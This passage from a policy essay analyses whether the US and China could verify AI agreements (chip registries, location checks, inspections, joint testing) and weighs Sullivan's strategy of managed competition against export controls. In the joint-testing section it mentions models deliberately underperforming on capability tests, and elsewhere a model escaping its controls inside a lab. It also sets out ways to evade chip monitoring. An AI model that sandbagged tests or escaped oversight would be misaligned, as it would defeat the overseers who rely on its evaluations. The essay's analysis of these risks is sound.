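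Whether an agreement between two countries is enough depends on the danger it addresses. Washington and Beijing can settle most questions about their own armed forces between themselves, and no limit on frontier models would work if either stayed out. Safeguards against bioweapons need many more countries, because a terrorist group could exploit whichever country had the weakest rules. Sullivan's two-country talks would be a sensible place to draft those safeguards if other governments could change the text before being asked to sign it.

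## Could either country check the other's promises about AI?

Sullivan lists five differences between AI and nuclear weapons, starting with verification. He argues that algorithms are harder to count than missiles, and that finding out everything an algorithm can do is harder still. A government that can't check whether its rival is obeying a limit has to trust the rival or refuse the limit. In 1963, negotiators avoided that choice by leaving underground nuclear tests, which they couldn't check, out of the test ban treaty.

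Researchers who study verification mostly agree that nobody can count algorithms, so they propose counting equipment instead. A finished model is a computer file that someone can secretly copy and carry out of a building. But making a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a large building and power supply, and months of work, all of which leave traces.

Suppose the two governments banned training runs above 10^26 operations, a size that the largest runs had probably passed by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that:

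- 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds of work
- 90 days = 7.8 × 10^6 seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 32,000 chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW). The banned run would therefore need about 32 MW continuously for three months, roughly what 25,000 American homes use, making it harder to hide than a missile silo.

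Counting equipment answers only the first half of Sullivan's objection, though. Even if inspectors could prove that a run had stayed under a limit on operations, the governments would still need separate evidence that models under that limit were safe, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND.

### Finding the chips

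In a chip registry, each advanced chip gets a number at the factory, and its owner reports every sale and move. If the records are complete, a large undeclared group of chips shows up as a gap between the number made and the number accounted for. This is feasible because so few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need.

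Registering chips that companies have already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for 30 runs of the size in the example. A government could also evade the registry by smuggling chips through shell companies or making unregistered ones at home. China has its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

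A location check tests whether a chip is where a registry lists it. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They also note that an owner can cheat by sending replies along an indirect route, which makes the chip's location less certain, or by using faster cables, which makes the chip seem closer. Someone who takes over one of the servers can also fake the measurements. The method can't find chips that are still in a crate.

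Location checks are coming into use because Washington wants to stop chip smuggling. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool confirms the identity and location of chips for US government audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. The US chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a co-sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*,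 2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET at Georgetown University, concludes that the method is affordable and would generate leads for investigators, but that its weaknesses have received too little attention.

These location checks are an American way to monitor American exports, and Beijing has no reason to like them. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in a chip it sold there. Beijing would see location checks differently if they applied to both countries' chips and both governments could read the results, but nobody has built such a system.

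Inspectors can also visit data centres to compare serial numbers with the registry, check that the machines work, and leave cameras behind to show whether anyone removes them. Inspection needs no new technology, but it is slow and people can fool the inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegation that the conspirators filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. To guard against such tricks, inspectors could name a few chips at random and demand to see them within a day or two. Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre.

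Inspectors can only visit places they know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s partly because it concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. A government can use satellites to look for hidden data centres without the other country's permission. The best clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips takes up only about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers normally found on much bigger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

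Electricity records have the same limit, since a small data centre uses about as much power as many ordinary businesses. They also don't show what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and that no published study has measured how often monitoring it would raise a false alarm.

### Checking what the chips do

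Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask what the chips were used for. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, along with a record of the data and code used. The developer also gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that nobody can alter it later without the inspectors noticing. The inspectors pick a stretch of training at random, repeat it from one saved copy, and check whether the result matches the next. If it does, the record for that stretch is probably accurate.

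The inspectors then add up the chip time. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in 90 days, and the banned run would use about 2.9 million of them. An operator who can account for more than 6.1 million has shown that the run didn't take place there. If the run could have been split among several sites, though, each would have to account for nearly all its time. Operators could also cheat by designing code or data that passes the repeat test while doing something else.

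These training records contain the developer's most valuable secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses going further, by having inspectors review training code for forbidden new methods. No American company would hand that code to Chinese officials, and a Chinese company would be just as reluctant to show its own to Americans. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest repeating the work in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

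Secure hardware is meant to let one country check the other's promises without learning its secrets. Some chips already have a sealed area that can run a program and certify the result without letting even the chip's owner see inside. A future version could certify that a training run had stayed below the limit and disclose nothing else. Ansari reports that current versions don't cover work spread over many chips, which rules out frontier training. Ansari also reports that researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on ordinary processors.

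The other problem is who makes the hardware, since each government would suspect a device designed in the other's country. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting taps on the cables that carry data in and out of a group of chips and recording the traffic for later checking. The design is still only an outline.

Joint testing addresses the second half of Sullivan's objection because it examines what a model can do. Officials from both countries would agree on tests, such as one for whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and run them on each other's models. A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker version than the one it uses, or by training the model to do badly on the tests. A capable model might also perform below its ability without being told to. Even in an honest test, failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model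 lacks it.

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods by readiness. The table uses those ratings for every method except joint testing, where the rating follows Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | Readiness | Secrets it could expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Needs engineering but no new research | Who owns how many chips |
| Location checks | Same, for the software version | Roughly where each chip is |
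| On-site inspection | Usable now | The size, layout and suppliers of a data centre |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Usable now for large sites | When a site is busy |
| Training records | Needs research | The model, its data and its code |
| Secure hardware | Needs research, then years to replace older chips | Little by design, but possibly everything if it has a flaw |
| Joint testing | Simple versions soon, but the science is immature | What the model can do, and what the testers know about weapons |

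The methods that are ready expose few secrets but also show little about what the chips are doing. More revealing methods need further research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that chips with those controls would take another four years to become common.

Baker and colleagues would add older methods that rely on people: protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff, and spying. These could begin soon, though their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. An operation with 32,000 chips would involve a large staff, any of whom might talk, but a government could run a small one with a few trusted engineers.

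### How the target shrinks

The run in the example is easy to see partly because it is in one place. If it were split among four sites, each would have about 8,000 chips and draw 8 MW, just under the level that satellites can reliably detect. If it were split among 32, each would look like a hospital from above. The number of buildings to check also rises sharply as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

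A split run is slower because the sites have to keep exchanging results, but this is becoming less of an obstacle. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, so this doesn't prove that a government could hide a frontier run in the same way. A government willing to wait a year wouldn't have to split the work, because about 8,000 chips at a single 8 MW site could finish the same run in that time.

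Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave each small group of chips. A group could still answer users' questions, which takes little traffic, but could not train a model together with other groups. Someone would have to install and guard the limit, so it would work only at sites that inspectors already know about.

Better training methods are a bigger problem because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that this requirement halves every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10 times a year but calls the method "quite unreliable". *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from 3 to 60 times. The table applies three of these figures to a model that takes 32,000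 chips and 90 days to train today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years | Power after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 times | 12,000 | 4,400 | 4.4 MW |
| 10 times | 3,200 | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 60 times | 540 | 9 | About as much as a few kitchen ovens |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the run drops below the 10 MW level in just over a year. This would not break the agreement, because the new run uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. For the limit to stay equally effective, the governments would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would make violations harder to find.

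Some evidence suggests that small projects gain less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that progress over a decade may have been only about 20-fold for very small training runs, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for large ones. But a hidden project with 320 chips could do 10^24 operations in 90 days, far more than the roughly 10^16 used in those small runs, so it would probably still benefit a great deal.

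The strictest proposals already set their limits this low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban runs above 10^24 operations and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Satellites could not enforce these limits, so the proposal depends on tracking every chip from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would still work as the limit falls, but finding hidden ones would not. Each year without a registry adds chips that inspectors would later have to find.

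### Which promises are easiest to check?

The two governments might make promises other than a limit on training. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), sorts possible agreements by how well countries could verify them now and after five years of serious effort. The rating for rules about computing in data centres goes from "no" to "yes". Rules about AI in weapons improve only from "very limited" to "limited", because weapons move around and armed forces won't let a rival examine their software. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they think physical access can often replace missing technology. That would require governments to let foreign inspectors into their most important data centres, which Washington and Beijing show no sign of doing.

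| Promise | What the other government could see | How checkable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on training | Chips, buildings, power and, with access, records | Large runs partly now; much better after years of work |
| Notice of AI incidents | Whether a warning came, if the incident later becomes known | Partly, and only afterwards |
| No sabotage of the other's AI | The damage, but often not who did it | Poorly |
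| Human control of nuclear launch | Almost nothing | Hardly at all |

The promise the two governments have already made about nuclear weapons is the hardest to check. A visitor to a command post could watch an officer turn a key without learning whether software could also send the order, and a programmer could change the software the day after the visit. The same difficulty applies to Trump and Xi's broader promise, made in Shenzhen in November 2026, to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how that will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

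Both countries may still keep a promise that nobody can check, as long as neither sees an advantage in secretly handing the decision to a machine.

The two governments have also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Each government could most easily check whether the other was reporting the incidents that affected it most. If an American model broke into a Chinese bank, the bank would probably notice, and Beijing would know whether Washington had reported it. But if the model escaped its controls and stayed inside an American laboratory, Beijing might never find out. The governments would first have to define an incident, since otherwise either could say that an event it hadn't reported didn't count.

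A promise not to sabotage the other country's AI would cover acts such as damaging a data centre or corrupting a model's training data. A fire at a data centre is easy to notice but may be an accident. Corrupted data could be harder to notice, because researchers might mistake the result for an ordinary failed experiment. In both cases, the victim would have to prove who was responsible and that a government had ordered it. The United States and China have already tried a promise with the same weakness.

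### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. To prove a violation, an investigator had to show who had broken in, that a government was behind it, and that the purpose was to help a business. The purpose was often the hardest to prove, because air forces and aircraft manufacturers both want jet engine designs.

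The agreement provided for a hotline and regular meetings between ministers, but no inspectors. Most of the public evidence came from private security companies, which investigate break-ins for their customers. FireEye, an American firm, reported in 2016 that successful intrusions by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen sharply. Some American officials and analysts took this as a sign that Beijing was at least partly keeping its word.

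The timing makes that less certain. FireEye dated the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption within it. The United States also threatened sanctions in the weeks before the summit. The agreement may therefore have confirmed a change that American pressure and Chinese domestic politics had already begun.

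Other analysts believe that China mostly changed its methods. They think the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilful and chose their targets more carefully. Fewer break-ins could then have been detected because China hid them better, not because it held back. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A month later, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies and linked the campaign to the ministry. Beijing denied the accusations.

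A third possibility is that China held back for a year or two and resumed as relations worsened. This is probably the best reading of the public evidence, since it fits both the early decline and the later charges. But no outsider can be sure, because nobody knows how many break-ins went undetected. That uncertainty damaged the agreement, since Americans who distrusted China could treat any new intrusion as proof of cheating, and Chinese officials could dismiss each accusation as politics. An agreement on AI sabotage would probably lead to the same argument, and fewer private investigators could supply evidence because few outsiders can examine a frontier laboratory's systems.

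### Steps that need no checking

Some steps are worth taking even if the other government cheats. Washington lowers its risk of being blamed for an attack if it warns Beijing that a model has escaped a test, whether or not Beijing would do the same. Each government also benefits from securing its companies' models against theft, keeping people in its nuclear chain of command, and explaining its military terms to the other.

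The two countries could also share ways to test models. The Carnegie Endowment argues that methods for detecting dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading human control, could be among the most valuable things to exchange. If China ignored an American test, the United States would lose little. But a detailed test for bioweapons skills could teach someone what to look for, so officials would have to choose what to send. Carnegie recommends sharing that is "limited and strategic".

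Nearly everything Sullivan asks for, including talks, warnings and discussion of shared dangers, can happen without either government trusting the other's figures. His point about verification is therefore a good reason not to expect early limits on AI, but it doesn't weaken the case for starting talks. The difficulty of verification would become a serious obstacle if the talks succeeded and the governments wanted an agreement that one of them could gain by breaking.

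They could prepare for that by working on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published in November, calls for research on methods that both countries could trust. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and teams that try to defeat each method. The two governments could begin with a small data centre that holds no secrets. Engineers from both countries would install the cameras, meters and cable taps, and then each team would try to hide a training run from the other.

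## Can the United States seek a lead over China and still hold useful talks?

Engineers on such a project would represent governments that are fighting over chips, a fight Sullivan helped start. As National Security Advisor, he wanted the largest possible American lead in computing. The two presidents have made several short agreements about AI since the first chip controls in 2022, but no official AI talks have lasted long enough to show that diplomacy can continue alongside the rivalry.

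### From the largest possible lead to the small yard

The United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, so it could sell China better chips as its own improved. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech to a technology summit in September 2022, Sullivan (2022) rejected this "sliding scale". For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also praised the export controls that the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and said such controls could be used to impose costs on adversaries.

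The first controls on China followed three weeks later, on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, tightened them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as keeping China from getting critical technologies to modernise its armed forces.

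Sullivan's best-known description of the policy is more modest than his 2022 speech. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) said that Washington was protecting its most important technologies with "a small yard and high fence", meaning that it would restrict only a few technologies but guard those tightly. He denied Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade" and said the controls would stay focused on technology that could shift the military balance.

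These two aims are hard to combine for AI chips. A government that wants the largest possible lead never has a reason to stop adding restrictions, but a small yard needs a clear boundary, and the same chip can train a model for an air force or a hospital. In 2025, host Nathan Labenz suggested to Sullivan on The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that the controls now seemed to deny China the general economic benefits of AI. Sullivan said he didn't want to deny anyone an AI doctor, but conceded that generative AI had changed his team's thinking about what belonged in the yard. He said Chinese technology companies' ties to the military made it impossible to allow civilian use while forbidding military use.

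In December 2024 the Biden administration accordingly extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to more chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued a rule requiring licences to export advanced chips to much of the world. The controls still covered few enough technologies to be called a "small yard", but by then they affected more countries and businesses than that phrase suggests.

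### Managed competition

Sullivan calls his general approach "managed competition". He told The Cognitive Revolution that the two countries should "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. He expects neither country to win outright, and he considers the rivalry a "chronic condition" that no grand bargain can resolve. He compares the approach to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow built up their forces while discussing limits on them.

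In that interview, he said the United States should stay ahead at the frontier, prevent any other country from getting so far ahead that it can threaten Americans at will, and keep talking to avoid miscalculation. Beijing could adopt the last two aims for itself without contradiction. But both countries can't be ahead, so the first leaves China to accept second place or keep trying to escape it. When Labenz asked whether each country would have to give up seeking strategic dominance, Sullivan said that some uncertainty was better than a declaration either way. That is a normal answer from a diplomat, but it leaves Beijing to guess whether Washington would be content with a lead of a few months or wants permanent supremacy.

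Sullivan has developed the theory further since leaving office. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay published in late January, ask three questions about the future. Will AI reach superintelligence or level off for a while? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy to copy? Is China racing for the frontier? The possible answers combine into eight "worlds", and the best policy on chips and talks differs among them:

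| If superintelligence is possible and... | Chip controls | Agreements on restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| copying is hard and China is racing | As tight as Washington can enforce | Plausible but fragile, since each side could gain by cheating |
| copying is easy and China is racing | Less useful, or useless if China has good chips of its own | Hard to enforce, but the shared danger could make a deal more viable |
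| copying is hard and China is not racing | Still needed to protect the lead | Less necessary, since Washington could slow down alone |

Sullivan and Feldman's scenarios suggest that chip controls matter most in the scenario where an agreement would be most fragile, though they do not draw the comparison themselves. Sullivan (2026) is more optimistic in *The Tech High Ground*, published a few months later. He writes that "competition is not inconsistent with cooperation" and that greater technological capacity will give Washington more leverage to secure agreements on managing risk.

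The claim about leverage is the weakest part of the theory. A lead helps a negotiator who is willing to trade some of it away, but Sullivan isn't. He writes that relaxing the controls on advanced computing would surrender one of the most decisive advantages the United States and its allies have. If the United States won't offer chips, China has a reason to catch up before it negotiates.

Sullivan could answer that a lead gives the United States other things to trade. The country with the best models usually discovers their dangers first, so it can offer early warnings and tests that its rival would want. An impressive new model might also frighten the rival into talking. Singer thought that conditions for talks were much better in May 2026 than in 2024, partly because American models had begun to find security flaws that experts had missed for decades and because Chinese models would soon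 be able to do the same. This would be real leverage, but it comes more from shared fear than from the size of the American lead.

### Does Beijing hear "safety" as "containment"?

One objection to managed competition is that the controls have led Beijing to see American talk of AI safety as a cover for holding China back. Chinese officials come close to saying so. After a new American chip rule in November 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese technology companies, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) said Biden's national security strategy showed a "Cold War mentality" and discussed it alongside Sullivan's speech on keeping the technological lead.

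These criticisms are about national security. The claim that "AI safety" is also a pretext is a further inference, which Sullivan's own account of Chinese distrust makes plausible. But Beijing was suspicious of American proposals on nuclear risk long before 2022, so the chip controls probably deepened its distrust without creating it.

Labenz put a more alarming version of the objection to Sullivan. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor before its reserves ran out. If chips now matter as oil did then, China might feel similarly cornered. Sullivan replied that the controls covered only the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, unlike a full oil embargo, and that he had seen no evidence that Beijing was thinking of war over them. He pointed out that people who call the controls provocative often also say they don't work, and he thought Chinese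 leaders believed they don't work. He added that China restricts its own exports too, and that nobody expects the United States to attack China over that.

This answers the comparison with Japan well but not the worry about trust. A policy can fail to stop Chinese companies and still convince Chinese officials that Washington wants to keep their country behind. Sullivan said in 2022 that he wanted the largest possible lead, so they don't have to infer that from the rules.

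His better reply is that Beijing can resent the controls and still make agreements, as it did in Lima. The objection is right that the controls make agreement harder, but they don't make it impossible.

### Do talks hold the leader back?

Hawks in Washington, by contrast, object that managed competition is too weak. Matt Pottinger, who was Trump's deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who chaired the House committee on China, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the United States should try to win the competition rather than manage it. They thought Biden put calm relations and diplomatic process ahead of results. Oren Cass, head of the conservative think tank American Compass, had made a related complaint about trade in a set of responses to Sullivan's 2023 speech published by Brookings. He called limited restrictions insufficient and said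 the two economies had to separate.

Others fear that attention to safety will make the United States lose the lead. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Senator Ted Cruz has argued that if there are to be killer robots, they should be American. Sullivan told the Harvard forum in October 2026 that he saw no difference between American killer robots and Chinese ones, according to The Harvard Crimson.

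In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan replies that companies and officials hesitate to adopt a technology they don't trust, so safety standards help the United States move faster. This argument has some merit, particularly for hospitals, banks and armed forces. But it supports safety testing at home, which a country can do without international talks, and it doesn't show that talks with China would be harmless.

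Most of what Sullivan wants from talks would not slow either country's AI development. An American laboratory can keep training its next model while diplomats agree on how to report an accident. Only an agreement to limit development would slow the leading country, and Sullivan said at Harvard that he did not think China was ready for one.

The fear that China could use the talks as leverage is better founded, since its delegation went to Geneva in 2024 hoping to loosen the chip controls. If Washington badly wanted the talks to continue, Beijing could threaten to leave whenever a new control was due. American negotiators could guard against this by treating the talks as useful to both countries and refusing to make concessions in exchange for China's attendance. They might then have fewer meetings, but China would have less to gain by walking out.

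### Chips for safety

The most obvious concession the United States could offer is access to chips. Singer, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, describes a "chips for safety" deal as one in which Washington eases its export controls and Beijing promises stronger AI safety measures in return. He says the United States should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024 under Biden. He gives little explanation, though he also thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Sullivan doesn't discuss such a deal in *The Tech High Ground*, but he argues against relaxing the controls, which rules it out.

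There are good reasons to be wary of trading chips for safety promises. China would keep the chips even if it later broke its promises, and Americans would find it hard to tell whether it had. The chips would also help Chinese companies build the powerful models that the promises were meant to make safe. Washington might also be trading chips for something China would do anyway. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, already tests for extreme risks, with results similar to Anthropic's.

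The case for a trade is that China has little reason to accept burdensome limits without getting something it values. A cautious version might let Chinese companies rent time on chips rather than buy them. Chinese companies already rent computing power in other countries, and Washington could require a licence for this, which it would withdraw if a company stopped meeting agreed safety standards. Beijing might well refuse to let a foreign government judge its companies, and a company that lost its licence would keep any models it had already trained. But the United States would not be giving China permanent possession of the chips in exchange for a promise.

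Washington has eased its chip export controls without asking for safety promises. In 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier limits. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that this contradicted the administration's stated aim of denying China high-end computing. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue.

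The H200 rule took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such sales, and they now judge each application separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets several conditions:

- A company may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to American customers.
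- The sales must not delay American orders.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

These conditions protect American supply and security, but none requires Chinese developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. Anyone who thinks chips are too valuable to trade for safety should presumably object even more to selling them for a share of the revenue.

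### What happened after each shock?

If managed competition works, talks should survive new restrictions. The record is mixed, partly because there were often no AI talks to interrupt.

| Shock | AI talks at the time | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US tightens chip controls, October 2023 | None yet | Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks a month later |
| US restricts memory and more chipmaking equipment, December 2024 | Stalled after one round | No second round |
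| China restricts rare earths, October 2025 | None | A trade truce within weeks, but no AI talks |
| US allows H200 sales, January 2026 | None | An agreement in May to hold AI talks |
| US restricts remote access to chips, November 2026 | Agreed in September | The summit goes ahead, with new promises on AI |

The 2023 case supports Sullivan fairly well. The new controls took effect on 17 November, two days after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, so Xi agreed to talks knowing that the controls were coming. But the chip dispute probably helped to end the talks after one session. By December 2024 the talks had stalled anyway and Biden was about to leave office, so we can learn little from the new controls that month.

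China's rare-earth controls show how quickly the rivalry can escalate. In late September 2025 Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list. On 9 October Beijing announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. It also said it would closely scrutinize uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

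Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but he and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended its new controls for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the wider blacklist until 9 November 2026. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* observed that the truce dominated the headlines while the contest over AI drew little attention.

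The episode weakens the hawks' claim about leverage. American industry needs Chinese minerals, so Beijing won a suspension of American export rules without holding any AI talks. The episode also weakens Sullivan's theory a little. The two governments dealt with the crisis because it immediately threatened both economies, while action on AI risk is easier to postpone.

The H200 rule, by contrast, loosened chip controls. If those controls were the main obstacle to talks, the rule should have helped, and the two governments did agree to talks four months later. But by then they also had new reasons for concern, including the abilities of the latest models, and nobody outside the two governments can separate the effects of the rule from those of the new concerns.

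The US rule of 16 November 2026 is the best test so far, because Washington issued it after the two governments had agreed on official AI talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The rule came out as Trump left for China to meet Xi. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) adds that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must get licences to import the chips. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, and it repeals Biden's global licensing rule, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

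Reuters reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the protocol with China on non-state actors, so one department was working on both restriction and cooperation, as Sullivan's theory requires. But the rule may not reflect a settled strategy. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions in the administration over foreign chip sales.

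Beijing responded angrily but did not rule out the meeting. The foreign ministry said the rule went against understandings between the two countries. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked to return to consultation. Trump and Xi met that week and made their promises about human control of military decisions and a channel for AI incidents. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported afterwards that analysts expected the chip curbs to test the improved relationship.

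The summit survived, which is better evidence for managed competition than anything from Sullivan's time in office. But it was easy to save because both presidents had prepared for it and wanted it to succeed. Working-level officials will have to keep meeting for months while Chinese companies lose access to computing power, which is the stage at which the Geneva talks failed.

### What a six-month lead changes

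Sullivan estimates that the United States leads by six months. At Harvard he credited this lead mainly to better access to advanced chips, according to The Harvard Crimson. He said China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. If those figures are right, most of China's advanced computing power depends on gaps in the American controls. The November rule was meant to close one of the largest gaps, so it could lengthen the lead considerably if Washington enforces it.

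A six-month lead can also mean a large difference in ability. At the pace AISI estimated for hacking, a model six months ahead could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival could. But Sullivan was speaking about AI in general, not just hacking, and estimates of the lead vary. Ylli Bajraktari, who heads the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, agreed at the same event that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

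The size of the lead affects what each country wants from talks:

| | Large lead | Small lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | Can slow down alone and has less need of an agreement | Risks losing the lead if it slows down alone, so needs the follower to slow down too |
| Follower | Sees a freeze as permanent inferiority | Loses less from a freeze, but may prefer to wait if it expects to overtake |

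The American–Soviet missile freeze of 1972 fits this pattern, since Moscow accepted it only after catching up in land-based missiles. By the same logic, the chip controls make China less likely to accept a limit on AI development, because they lengthen the American lead. The controls also give Washington more room to slow down on its own if a new model proves dangerous. But Sullivan and Feldman see that option mainly in a world where China isn't racing, and few American officials now believe that's the case.

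The prospect of superintelligence would change these incentives. If a model could rapidly improve itself, even a six-month lead might become permanent. The leader would then be most tempted to continue development when stopping mattered most, and the follower might consider theft or sabotage. Both would have good reasons to want an agreement beforehand, but neither could be sure the other would keep it.

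Talks about accidents and misuse depend much less on who is ahead. A short lead even makes cooperation on safeguards against terrorists more urgent for Washington, because a dangerous ability in an American model may soon appear in a Chinese one that anyone can download. If the lead stayed at six months and a negotiation took over a year, as the one before Lima did, Chinese developers would match any ability that worried American officials when talks began, well before the two governments agreed on what to do about it.

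## What does Beijing say and do about AI risk?

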